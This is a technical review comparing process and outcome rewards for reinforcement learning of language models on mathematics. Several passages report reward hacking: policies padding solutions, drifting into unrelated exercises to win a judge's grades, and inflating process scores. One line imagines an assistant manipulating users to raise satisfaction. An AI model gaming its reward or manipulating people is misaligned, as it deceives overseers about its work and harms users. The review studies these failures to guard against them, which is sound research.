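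If process rewards alone could match outcome rewards, they would be very valuable where no answers exist, because outcome rewards can't be used there. But these experiments don't reproduce that situation, since the policies trained on mathematics problems with known answers and the PRMs had learned from similar problems. The researchers also used the answers to monitor the experiments, even when the policy did not train on them. Cheng and colleagues spotted the hacking at step 270 because they were logging answer accuracy, and they chose their best checkpoints by test accuracy. A developer with only the PRM's scores would have seen the reward rise and might have kept the collapsed model. A small set of problems with known answers would be enough to detect the collapse, but in some fields even that is hard to obtain.

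Evidence from subjects other than mathematics is limited to ranking answers. Zhang and colleagues retrained CRM, an ordinary PRM and PQM on step-labelled solutions from many fields and used them to choose among 64 answers to each question. The answers chosen by CRM were correct on 66.4% of physics questions, compared with 60.3% for the ordinary PRM, and on 51.3% of history questions, compared with 48.7%. They did not use these scores to train a policy, which is the stage at which the mathematical PRMs had failed.

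## Combining process rewards with the answer check

When answers are known, developers can train on both rewards at once, most simply by adding them. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding a PRM's average step score, with a weight of 0.8, to the result of the answer check. Under GRPO, all three models did worse with the sum than with the answer check alone. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 35.3% instead of 37.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 47.3% instead of 49.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 15.7% instead of 23.6% for Llama-3.2-3B. The policies wrote longer and longer solutions, repeating steps that raised the average score.

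When process rewards are added to the reward for a correct answer, a wrong solution made of plausible steps can earn much of the reward a right one does. Min-form credit, which Cheng and colleagues combined with answer checks on a tenth of the problems, limits the reward from extra steps but doesn't fix this weakness. Several methods from late 2025 and 2026 instead give the final answer priority and use process scores only for finer distinctions, though they differ on whether to make those distinctions among right solutions or wrong ones.

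### Groups that teach nothing

GRPO compares each solution with the others in its group, so under an answer check it learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong solutions. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G solutions get the same result is

$$p^{G} + (1-p)^{G}$$

If each solution independently has probability p of being correct, the chance that eight solutions to a problem are all correct or all wrong is under 1% when p is 0.5, 43% when p is 0.9 or 0.1, and 66% when p is 0.95 or 0.05.

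As a policy improves, more of its groups contain only correct solutions. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems with the answer check, and the share of solutions with an advantage of zero rose from about 40% to 69%. That share includes solutions from groups that were entirely wrong, so the policy had not mastered all of those problems. Over the same period, accuracy stopped rising on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 olympiad-level problems.

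For a weaker policy, groups in which every sample is wrong are the larger concern. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got every sample wrong on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and on 39.9% after one pass through the data. On a harder set, the figures were 82.9% and 78.2%.

### PAPO's two advantages

PAPO (process-aware policy optimization) adds a grade for the reasoning in solutions that reach the right answer. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, reads the problem, a reference solution and the policy's solution. It gives 1 if every step is correct, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Tan and colleagues call this a process reward, but it is one grade per solution, not a score per step. They adapted the grading instructions from *DeepSeekMath-V2*.

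Write c for the result of the answer check (1 or 0), g for the grade, and C for the set of right solutions in a group. PAPO starts from GRPO's usual advantage for the answer check, the outcome advantage, and adds a process advantage based on the grade:

$$A^{\text{proc}}_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{g_i - \text{mean}_C(g)}{\text{std}_C(g)} & \text{if } c_i = 1 \text{ and } |C| \ge 2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

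$$A_i = A^{\text{out}}_i + A^{\text{proc}}_i$$

The process advantage compares right solutions only with one another. For example, a group of four might have three right solutions, with grades of 1, 0.5 and 0. The last column shows what GRPO would give if the reward were the product of c and g, a simpler combination that Tan and colleagues also tested.

| Solution | Outcome advantage | Process advantage | PAPO's total | Product as reward |
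|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, grade 1 | +0.58 | +1.22 | +1.80 | +1.51 |
| Right, grade 0.5 | +0.58 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.30 |
| Right, grade 0 | +0.58 | −1.22 | −0.65 | −0.90 |
| Wrong | −1.73 | 0 | −1.73 | −0.90 |

Under the answer check alone, the third solution would get as much credit as the first, although its reasoning is fatally flawed. PAPO makes the third solution less probable, but penalises it less than the fourth, whose answer is wrong. If the fourth answer were also correct, the answer check would give all four solutions an advantage of zero, while the grades would still distinguish between them.

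Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences in grade. If seven of eight correct solutions have a grade of 1, the eighth gets a process advantage of −2.65 whether its own grade is 0.5 or 0. A minor omission is then penalized as heavily as a fatal flaw, and so is a solution that the judge marks down by mistake. With groups of eight, the size Tan and colleagues used, a correct solution still always has a higher total advantage than a wrong one, but larger groups don't guarantee this. If 12 of 16 solutions are correct and only one of the 12 has a lower grade, its total advantage is −2.74, compared with −1.73 for the wrong solutions.

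### Four ways to train the same model

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with four rewards. The accuracies on OlympiadBench, in per cent, were:

| Reward | Best accuracy | Later course |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 46.3, at update 750 | fell to 43.0 by update 1,090 |
| Grade alone | 44.0, within 300 updates | fell to 2.4 by update 700 |
| Product of the two | 46.7 | stayed close to the answer check throughout |
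| PAPO | 51.3 | still ahead, by 8.3 points, at update 1,090 |

Training on the grade alone went well at first. After about 300 updates, the solutions began to lengthen quickly, eventually reaching around 6,500 tokens, while accuracy fell. Accuracy dropped from 29.6% to 2.4% between updates 600 and 700, and the reward later reached its maximum of 1.0. The researchers explain that the judge gave higher grades to solutions that looked thorough, so each update favoured longer text.

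One of their examples asks for all positive integers n for which n² + 1 divides n! + 1. In all three samples, the collapsed policy began correctly, then switched to an unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors, solved it neatly and gave its answer, 2, instead of the correct answer, 1. Rahman and colleagues' policy had exploited a different reward model in the same way, but here the judge even had a reference solution to compare with.

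The judge had looked reliable on the untrained model's solutions. On a set of 500, its grade matched the majority of three human graders 91.2% of the time, and 94.6% of the time when the answer was right. Agreement was about the same for short and long solutions. But this check covered only text written before training, so it could not show what the policy would learn to write after hundreds of updates against the judge.

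PAPO prevents this because a solution with a wrong answer gets no credit for its grade. Its solutions still became long, reaching about 4,600 tokens, compared with at most about 1,700 under the product. To test whether length explained the gain, Tan and colleagues replaced the grade with the solution's length, again only among correct solutions. Accuracy peaked at 47.0% and ended at 40.5%. Random grades did worse than the answer check from the start and peaked at about 42% to 43%. The content of the grades therefore matters, and larger updates alone do not produce the gain.

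### Why PAPO beat the product

The PAPO paper attributes much of the gain to groups in which every answer is right, where the grades restore a signal. It also says that the product fails because it leaves these groups with almost no signal. That can't be correct, because when every answer is right, the product equals the grade, and GRPO's normalisation turns it into exactly PAPO's process advantage. The two methods differ only when a group contains wrong solutions.

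In those groups, the product gives a correct solution with a grade of 0 the same reward as a wrong one, as in the table above. If a group for a hard problem contains only one correct solution and the judge grades it 0, the group provides no training signal, whereas PAPO would still reinforce that solution.

Two other results suggest that ranking right solutions within mixed groups matters more than providing a training signal in uniform ones. Halving the weight of the process advantage lowered the OlympiadBench score by about three points, yet the share of solutions with zero advantage hardly changed. PAPO also improved on DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards uniform groups and samples new ones, raising Qwen3-4B from 55.0% to 61.1% on OlympiadBench. If the PAPO run also discarded uniform groups, there were no entirely right groups in which the grades could make a difference.

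The judge's quality also matters. With a finer five-level scale and GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, accuracy on OlympiadBench rose from 51.3% to 54.7%. *PRIME*, a benchmark for models that check derivations as well as answers (unrelated to Cui and colleagues' method of the same name), reports that a policy gains more from training with a checking model that is more accurate on the benchmark. On three sets of competition problems, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 7 to 9 points higher than it did when trained with outcome checks alone.

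PAPO's judge adds information that the answer check doesn't have, from a reference solution and a capable second model. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning from a stronger model, as in some of the experiments without an answer check.

Tan and colleagues also found gains at other model sizes. Averaged over six benchmarks, PAPO scored higher than the answer check by 3.2 points for a 3-billion-parameter model, 3.1 for 7 billion and 5.3 for 14 billion. A later version of the paper repeats the training with three random seeds for each of five model configurations. PAPO scores higher in 28 of 30 comparisons, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall result.

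### PROF keeps solutions on which the signals agree

Ye and colleagues' method, PROF (process consistency filter), uses process scores to choose which solutions to train on, not as part of the reward. The policy generates more solutions than it will train on. A public PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scores every step, and the training code averages the scores for each solution and penalises solutions with only one step or too many. It then keeps the correct solutions with the highest averages and, in one version, the incorrect solutions with the lowest. Ordinary GRPO with the answer check then trains the policy on the remaining solutions.

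Suppose six of eight solutions are correct and the policy will train on four. PROF keeps the two highest-scoring correct solutions and both incorrect ones. It balances the two kinds as evenly as possible so that the group stays informative. A second version, PROF-POS, filters only the correct solutions by score and picks the incorrect ones at random.

The average accuracies on five benchmarks, in per cent, were:

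| Model | Answer check | Filtering right solutions | Filtering both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

Filtering both right and wrong solutions with the process reward model (PRM) helped the two Qwen models but made the Llama model do worse than it did with the answer check alone. The PRM had been trained on solutions by Qwen models, so it may have scored Llama's wrong solutions inaccurately. Filtering only the right solutions improved all three models.

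Filtering takes extra compute because it discards text the policy has already generated. Ye and colleagues therefore compared two runs of the 7-billion-parameter model at equal compute, counting generation, training and the PRM's scoring. Both runs generated 16 solutions per problem, but one trained on all of them and the other kept only eight. The filtered run improved more for the same compute, especially on problems that the untrained model had never solved. This is a fairer test than most in this field, though it depends on their rough rule that a training pass takes three times as much compute as a generation pass.

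PROF also worked with a worse PRM, a public model with 1.5 billion parameters. The larger Qwen policy still averaged between 50.5% and 51.0%, while adding that PRM's scores to the reward gave 47.5%. Solutions grew longer under PROF, but without the runaway growth seen when the scores were added to the reward. Ye and colleagues also report sounder reasoning in the final solutions.

### PROGRS compares wrong solutions with one another

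Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, start from a different fault. PRMs often give high scores to fluent solutions that end in a wrong answer. Their method, PROGRS, subtracts the average score of the wrong solutions in a group from each of them. Right solutions keep their raw score:

$$A_i = A^{\text{out}}_i + \lambda \times \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if the answer is right} \\ S_i - \text{mean}_{\text{wrong}}(S) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

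S is again one number per solution. PROGRS scores each step with a version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B that other researchers adjusted to give better-calibrated probabilities. It then averages these scores in blocks of three steps and penalizes blocks in which the scores vary sharply.

In one example, the policy had to maximise an expression in four variables and assumed that all four were equal. Its answer, 3/4, was wrong, but the solution was tidy and scored 0.736. The wrong solutions in the group averaged 0.643, so centring reduced its bonus to 0.093.

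The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest level of MATH. Their abstract compares PROGRS using eight solutions per problem with an answer-check run using 16. When both used eight, PROGRS scored 74.9% on MATH-500 and 35.1% on OlympiadBench, while the answer-check run scored 68.4% and 31.3%. The MATH-500 score for PROGRS fell to 67.8% without centring, slightly below the answer check, and to 71.8% without the penalty for varying scores.

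Rezaei Ravari and colleagues centre rewards by subtracting the same number from every wrong solution in a group, but not from the right ones. This widens the gap between right and wrong solutions, so centring also strengthens the outcome reward. They argue that centring only reduces noise and leaves the average update unchanged, which would be true if they subtracted the number from every solution. An answer-check run with a larger outcome weight would have shown how much of the gain comes from the stronger outcome reward.

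The results are less clear for a 7-billion-parameter policy. PROGRS had the best scores on the three larger benchmarks, including 81.5% on MATH-500. On AMC 2023, however, it scored 57.0%, while one of the answer-check runs reached 66.0%.

### VeriGate scores steps only when every answer is wrong

VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong solutions, and uses a PRM only when every solution is wrong. Groups that are entirely right still provide no training signal, because Agrawal and colleagues regard those problems as solved.

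When no solution in a group reaches the right answer, VeriGate uses Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to score each step. For each step, it sums the scores from that step to the end of the solution, then normalises these sums across the group. *DeepSeekMath* had normalised the scores first and then summed them. The order matters because raw scores are positive, so their sums grow with the number of steps left.

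Take two wrong solutions, one with two steps and one with four, where the PRM gives every step 0.9. The steps are equally good, but the advantages are:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step solution | −0.16 | −1.09 | | |
| Four-step solution | +1.72 | +0.78 | −0.16 | −1.09 |

Training favours the opening of the longer solution simply because more steps follow it. Agrawal and colleagues prove that shifting or scaling all the sums in a group together does not change their method's advantages, and they present this as protection against reward hacking. Padding changes the sums unequally, so the proof doesn't cover it. The gate does limit padding, because a long wrong solution gains nothing once another solution in its group is right.

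The gate made a large difference in their tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The average accuracies over six benchmarks, calculated from their table, were:

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer check | 24.8 |
| Product of the step scores, no gate | 10.0 |
| Product of the step scores, with the gate | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step advantages, no gate | 21.7 |
| VeriGate without summing later scores | 25.3 |
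| VeriGate | 27.8 |

The versions without the gate used only the process reward model (PRM). With the gate, giving each solution a single reward worked nearly as well as rewarding each step separately, so most of the gain seems to come from having some training signal in groups where every solution was wrong.

The abstract reports improvements of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These are averages of relative gains, so one AIME question can change them a great deal. For the larger model, a rise on AIME from 6.67% to 10.00% counts as a 50% improvement. Mean accuracy rose by 3.0 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. Most of the smaller model's gain came from one benchmark, AMC. The best outcome-only run used Dr. GRPO, a modified GRPO that also uses only the answer check. It averaged 26.6%, 1.2 points below VeriGate.

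Agrawal and colleagues also trained on only the 2,969 MATH problems that the smaller policy had failed in every sample. The policy's success rate on those problems stayed close to zero even with the step scores. On MATH-500, it scored 35.0% with VeriGate and 20.0% with the answer check. But it had scored 39.8% with the answer check when trained on the full set of problems, so the step scores seem to have prevented damage more than they taught the policy to solve hard problems.

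### GRPO-VPS measures the policy's own confidence

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, need neither a PRM nor a judge. They cut each solution into segments at points where the policy was unsure of the next token. After each segment, they append the known correct answer and read off the probability that the policy gives it. The change in that probability is the segment's process score. If P is the probability after segment k, the advantage is

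$$A_{i,k} = c_i - \text{mean}(c) + 1.2\,(P_{i,k} - P_{i,k-1})$$

When half the solutions in a group are right, a segment of a wrong solution that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.1 to 0.4 has an advantage of −0.14, and one that lowers it from 0.4 to 0.1 has an advantage of −0.86. The policy therefore keeps more of the useful work in a failed attempt. A rise of more than 0.42 would make the advantage positive, so the final answer doesn't always determine whether a segment is reinforced or discouraged.

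This is progress as Setlur and colleagues define it, but with an unusual prover, which is the policy itself when forced to answer immediately. Computing it takes one additional pass over each solution instead of many completions. Like other progress scores, it doesn't reward padding, which may help explain why solutions were shorter than with GRPO. Their average length was 11% lower for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 14% lower for the 7-billion-parameter version and 23% lower for Gemma-2-2B.

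Wang and colleagues checked the signal against the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues and reported F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.80. These scores are weaker evidence than they sound, because a rule that called every step good would reach 0.75 if 60% of the labelled steps were good.

On the MATH test set, training on the process signal alone gave 50.1%, the outcome alone 68.8%, and both together 72.0%. Any weight between 0.8 and 1.4 worked about equally well. The paper's run that used a public process reward model under the same GRPO setup scored 0.3 points below plain GRPO for the smaller Qwen model and 0.8 points above it for the larger one. GRPO-VPS itself beat plain GRPO by only 1.1 points on the larger model.

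### Right solutions or wrong ones

The table gives each method's average gain over training the same starting model with the answer check alone, measured on the benchmarks in that method's paper. The gains are not comparable between rows because the models and benchmarks differ.

| Method | Source of the scores | Solutions affected | Gain in points | Solution length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPO | one grade from a language model | right | 3.1 to 5.3 | grew to about 4,600 tokens |
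| PROF | PRM, averaged over steps | right, or both | −0.9 to 3.0 | moderate growth |
| PROGRS, 1.5B | PRM, averaged over steps | both, but centred only if wrong | 4.9 | 3% shorter |
| VeriGate | PRM, per step | wrong, if the whole group is | 1.6 to 3.0 | not reported |
| GRPO-VPS | policy's probability of the known answer | both | 0.6 to 2.6 | 11% to 23% shorter |

Only VeriGate and GRPO-VPS give different steps of a solution different credit. The other three assign one number to the whole solution, so better credit assignment cannot explain their gains.

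The answer check rewards all correct solutions equally, even those that reached the answer by luck. Flawed reasoning that works on one problem will often fail on the next, so using process rewards to penalise it can raise accuracy on new problems. Process rewards can also help when applied to wrong solutions, because a weak policy produces little else on hard problems, and ordinary GRPO then has nothing to learn from.

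Ye and colleagues ran the only ablation that tested filtering on both right and wrong solutions in the same setting. Filtering right solutions by score helped most, and filtering only wrong ones helped less. Choosing at random within each group barely improved on GRPO. Ranking all solutions together gave the worst results, because wrong solutions often contain many correct steps and so have misleadingly high average scores. Filtering also helped a method that imitates only right solutions, where keeping the best four of eight raised its average from 37.8% to 39.3%.

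By contrast, Rezaei Ravari and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that centring the scores of right solutions, as PAPO does, lowered accuracy. However, PAPO also divides by the standard deviation and uses a judge that has seen a reference solution, so both results may hold. Tan and colleagues never graded wrong solutions in PAPO, and even their variant that normalised over the whole group gave wrong solutions a score of 0. That variant reached 49.6% on OlympiadBench, compared with 51.3% for PAPO. The VeriGate experiments did not try scores in groups where every solution was right.

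The starting policies also differ. Tan and colleagues removed problems that a reference model never solved, so fewer groups had no right answer. VeriGate's smaller policy failed completely on more than two-fifths of its training problems. Each team found process scores useful where its own policy most lacked a signal.

Scoring wrong solutions is riskier than scoring right ones, because VeriGate's gate opens mostly on hard problems, where the PRM is least reliable. In Agrawal and colleagues' plots, the PRM's scores match correctness fairly well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder sets. A developer with a dependable judge would do better to start with right solutions. PAPO and VeriGate act on different groups, so a developer could use both.

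Selecting problems by their predicted success rate can also reduce uniform groups, without any process score. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained on the problems whose predicted success rate was closest to one half. For the same number of generated tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Doubling the initial learning rate of ordinary GRPO came within half a point of the same result. They also added step-level progress, measured with fresh completions, to the advantage computed from the answer check. After the same number of updates, accuracy was within three points of training with the answer check alone when progress had a weight of 1 or less, and 12.4 points lower when the weight was 5.

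### Results outside mathematics

Tan and colleagues trained PAPO's policies only on mathematics but also tested them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and HumanEval, a programming benchmark. The change on GPQA ranged from a loss of 2.5 points for the smallest model to a gain of 8.0 for the largest. All four models improved on HumanEval, by 2.3 to 13.2 points.

Wang and colleagues used GRPO-VPS to train Qwen3-1.7B on questions from many subjects, including physics, business and economics. GRPO-VPS beat GRPO by 1.6 points on GPQA, 1.7 on MMLU-Pro (a broad test of academic knowledge) and 2.4 on TheoremQA (whose questions require applying theorems). Its solutions on MMLU-Pro were also about 5% shorter.

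An experiment with a search agent shows that such gains can depend heavily on the scorer. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. The process reward measured whether the agent had found the evidence listed in the dataset. The agent scored 46.8 before training, 47.3 after training with process rewards alone, 57.7 with outcome rewards alone, and 61.4 with both. When a language model's judgment of the evidence replaced the dataset's list, the agent trained with both rewards scored only 58.3, so adding process rewards gained 0.6 points instead of 3.7.

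## Whether process rewards produce more valid reasoning steps

Most of the experiments so far compared policies by final-answer accuracy. A policy can become more accurate by reasoning better or by finding shortcuts that happen to reach the right answer. Uesato and colleagues give teaching as a case where the difference matters. A program can easily discard solutions with wrong answers, but finding a false step in a solution with a right answer takes a careful reader.

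### Human marks in the 2022 comparison

Uesato and colleagues measured two error rates on GSM8K. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of solutions with right answers that contain at least one incorrect step. To estimate trace error, they had two people mark the steps of 200 such solutions from each model. At test time, every model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one. The error rates, in per cent, were:

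| Starting model | Reward in training | Chosen by | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few worked examples | answer check | majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| A few worked examples | answer check | ORM | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| A few worked examples | ORM | ORM | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |
| Written solutions | none | majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| Written solutions | answer check | majority vote | 20.2 | 12.1 (4.6–19.6) |
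| Written solutions | none | ORM | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
| Written solutions | none | PRM | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |
| Written solutions | answer check | ORM | 14.2 | 3.7 (0.5–6.9) |
| Written solutions | ORM | ORM | 12.7 | 3.4 (0.0–6.8) |
| Written solutions | PRM | PRM | 12.9 | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) |

(The lower figure in brackets counts only solutions in which both raters saw an error. The higher figure counts those in which either did.)

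In the last three rows, where the models had learned from written solutions and a reward model chose their answers, the training reward made almost no difference to trace error. The PRM, which had learned from human step labels, did no better than the ORM or the answer check. Choosing answers with a reward model had a much larger effect, cutting trace error from 11.4% to 4.4% without any reinforcement learning.

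The training reward seems to have affected trace error in models that started from a few worked examples. When an ORM chose the answers, trace error was 12.4% after training on whether the final answer was correct and 5.5% after training on ORM scores. The ORM had learned only from final answers, but its predictions agreed well with human labels for individual steps. The researchers therefore conclude that a low trace error requires either process feedback or a reward model that imitates it.

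The ranges in the table weaken that conclusion. Counting only errors that both raters found gives a trace error of 2.1% with the answer check and 2.6% with the ORM, which reverses the order. The ORM's advantage comes entirely from solutions on which the raters disagreed.

One of the researchers' examples shows how such disagreement could arise. A man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model calculates six masks a day, then writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", and multiplies to get 12. Each calculation is right, but the quoted statements make no sense. Readers could disagree about whether this is a reasoning error or a slip in wording.

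Uesato and colleagues also warn that mathematics may be a favourable case for outcome rewards, because a false step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other fields, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant might raise its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

### Marking steps without people

Human marking is too slow for thousands of long solutions, so later studies mostly use a language-model judge or a reference trace. The judge reads each solution and decides whether the reasoning is valid. It can assess any solution method, but it makes mistakes. A reference trace is a known correct derivation that a program compares with the policy's steps. The comparison is exact, but it rejects valid solutions that use a different derivation, and few tasks have a reference trace.

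A process reward model's own scores are a poor measure of whether reasoning steps are valid. Training labels made from completions record whether the right answer can still be reached from a step, rather than whether the step is valid. Averaging scores over steps can also hide a single fatal error. In Rezaei Ravari and colleagues' experiments, solutions with wrong answers had an average process score of about 0.56 out of 1.

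Evaluating a policy with the scorer that trained it, or a similar one, is circular and can overstate the improvement in its reasoning. Suppose that 30% of a policy's correct answers rest on flawed reasoning and the scorer can detect the flaw in two-thirds of those cases, giving a measured flaw rate of 20%. If training on its scores reduces the detectable flaws from 20% to 5% but increases the undetectable ones from 10% to 15%, the measured rate falls by a factor of four, while the true rate falls only from 30% to 20%.

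In Tan and colleagues' PAPO experiments, the judge agreed with human graders on 91% of the untrained model's solutions, but a policy trained only on the judge's grades still learned to exploit it. People therefore need to grade the trained policy's solutions as well.

### Steps matched to reference calculations

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (July 2026) compared process and outcome rewards on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). They trained it with GRPO on GSM8K, whose written solutions include intermediate calculations. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched those calculations, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The outcome reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. Three more runs used weighted mixtures of the two.

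The researchers measured accuracy on all 1,319 test problems and examined the reasoning on 45 of them, chosen to cover easy, medium and hard problems equally:

| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Share of valid traces | Difference in length from the reference, in steps | Share of steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 33.13 | 0.56 | 3.00 | 0.79 |
| Process only | 63.73 | 0.22 | 6.49 | 0.64 |
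| Outcome only | 53.75 | 0.40 | 3.64 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 process, 0.1 outcome | 61.10 | 0.60 | 3.49 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 process, 0.5 outcome | 57.40 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| 0.1 process, 0.9 outcome | 49.30 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The policy trained on process rewards alone was the most accurate, but its reasoning was the least valid. Of its 45 traces, 10 were valid, compared with 18 for outcome rewards and 25 for the untrained model. The paper's table contradicts the abstract's claims that process-only training gave higher step validity and lengths closer to the reference.

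With so few problems, the eight-trace difference between process-only and outcome-only training could be due to chance. The 17-trace difference between process-only training and the 0.9/0.1 mixture is less likely to be. But each reward was tested in only one training run, so even that difference may not recur if the training is repeated.

In the last column of the table, the process-only policy had the lowest share of matching steps, which is puzzling because its reward was based on that share. Palandye and colleagues suggest that rewarding each correct step separately can encourage a policy to write too many steps. But extra steps that match nothing lower the share, so the reward should have discouraged them.

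The low validity is easier to explain, because the reward checks the numbers in each step but not whether one step follows from another. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the errors, it often found contradictions and structural inconsistencies in the process-only solutions, but mostly faulty derivations and arithmetic in the outcome-only ones.

The ten-point gain in accuracy probably comes partly from the reference calculations, which show the policy how to solve each problem as well as the answer. In one test problem about putting crepe paper around a 20-by-15-foot rectangle, the outcome-only policy multiplied the sides, while the process-trained policies correctly added them to get the perimeter. Havrilla and colleagues had found that a similar reward slightly lowered accuracy, but their models had already learned from written solutions and so had less to gain from it.

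### Exact traces in logical puzzles

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, did not need a judge because they generated the problems with a program. It writes stories in which people sell, lend, break and repair objects, mixed with facts about family relations. Since the program creates each story, every correct step towards the answer is known.

The May 2026 study covers four kinds of reasoning. A deductive question might ask who has a chess piece after all the events. For an abductive question, the program leaves out one event or starting fact, and the model has to recover it by working backwards from the end of the story and comparing the states before and after each event. Inductive and analogy questions concern family relations. A solution counts as correct only if its answer and entire trace match the program's.

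The researchers first trained a model with 107 million parameters from scratch on simpler stories, then applied GRPO with the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} \lambda P + (1-\lambda) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

where P is 1 if the whole trace matches and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0, this is the plain answer check. Take a group of four solutions: one fully correct, one with a right answer but a faulty trace, and two with wrong answers. Under the answer check, both right answers get an advantage of +1. With λ = 0.8, the setting used in the main experiments, the fully correct solution gets +1.70 and the one with the faulty trace −0.24.

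Zhu and colleagues varied λ, the weight on the trace, from 0 to 1 for two mixtures of training stories. With the answer check alone, abductive performance fell below its level before reinforcement learning in both mixtures. A weight of 0.2 on the trace was enough to reverse the fall. Deductive performance improved most at 0.8, while the inductive and analogy gains stayed positive but fluctuated at weights above 0.2. The paper plots these results without listing the values, so the size of the abductive fall is uncertain.

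This is the most direct evidence that an outcome reward can damage the reasoning in a policy's solutions, but there is another possible explanation. The program also counts a trace as wrong if it cannot parse it. The model learned a strict format in initial training, and the answer check does not reward keeping to that format, so some of the lost performance may come from a change in how the model writes its steps. Plain answer accuracy at each value of λ would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the comparison uses only the strict measure.

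The same program also rewards and grades the traces. This is less worrying than with a language-model judge, because an exact-match check has no errors for the policy to exploit. But it means the experiment tests whether a policy learns to produce what it is rewarded for. The conditions are also nearly ideal, since every problem has a complete correct trace, which is rare in mathematics.

### The case that answer checks already improve reasoning

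Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding only correct final answers still makes reasoning more valid. Training on outcomes makes a single attempt more likely to succeed, but the untrained model often catches up when both models get many attempts, a pattern Shao and colleagues also noticed in *DeepSeekMath*. This pattern suggests that training only makes existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues reply that many of the untrained model's successes are right answers with flawed reasoning.

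They therefore propose CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought". It counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts has both a right answer and valid reasoning. If D of G sampled solutions meet both conditions, the estimate is

$$1 - \binom{G-D}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}$$

(Palandye and colleagues also report a "CoT-Pass@1", but theirs is ordinary answer accuracy.)

The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that another team had trained by rewarding correct answers. An 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged each solution several times. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the trained model scored clearly higher on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more informative because that exam appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The lead was less apparent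 on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and there was none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

CoT-Pass@K rises when a policy gets more answers right, even if the proportion of correct answers that rest on valid reasoning stays the same. That proportion is a better test, and Wen and colleagues tracked it while repeating the training run. It rose throughout the run, starting with the first updates, on both easy and hard training questions.

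Their training curves also show that after 180 updates, the policy answered most of the easy questions correctly in nearly every attempt, but the judge still found flawed reasoning in a substantial fraction of the solutions. Once every answer in a group was right, the answer check could no longer correct those flaws, but grades like PAPO's could.

Wen and colleagues support their results with a theorem. Let p be the share of solutions with valid reasoning, α the chance that a valid solution reaches the right answer, and β the same chance for an invalid one. For a large group, the average advantages under GRPO are

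$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for valid reasoning}, \qquad \frac{-p\,(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \ \text{ for invalid reasoning}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If valid reasoning succeeds more often than invalid reasoning, training makes it more common. With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, the averages are +0.97 and −0.24.

Particular reasoning errors can be exceptions to these averages. In the same example, 42% of all solutions are right. If some solutions assume without proof that a triangle is equilateral, and 60% of those reach the right answer, their average advantage is +0.36, so training reinforces the assumption. If the policy has memorised an answer, it may reach that answer whatever it writes beforehand. Then α and β are both close to 1, and training barely favours valid reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that their assumption can fail and that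 training may then reinforce incorrect reasoning.

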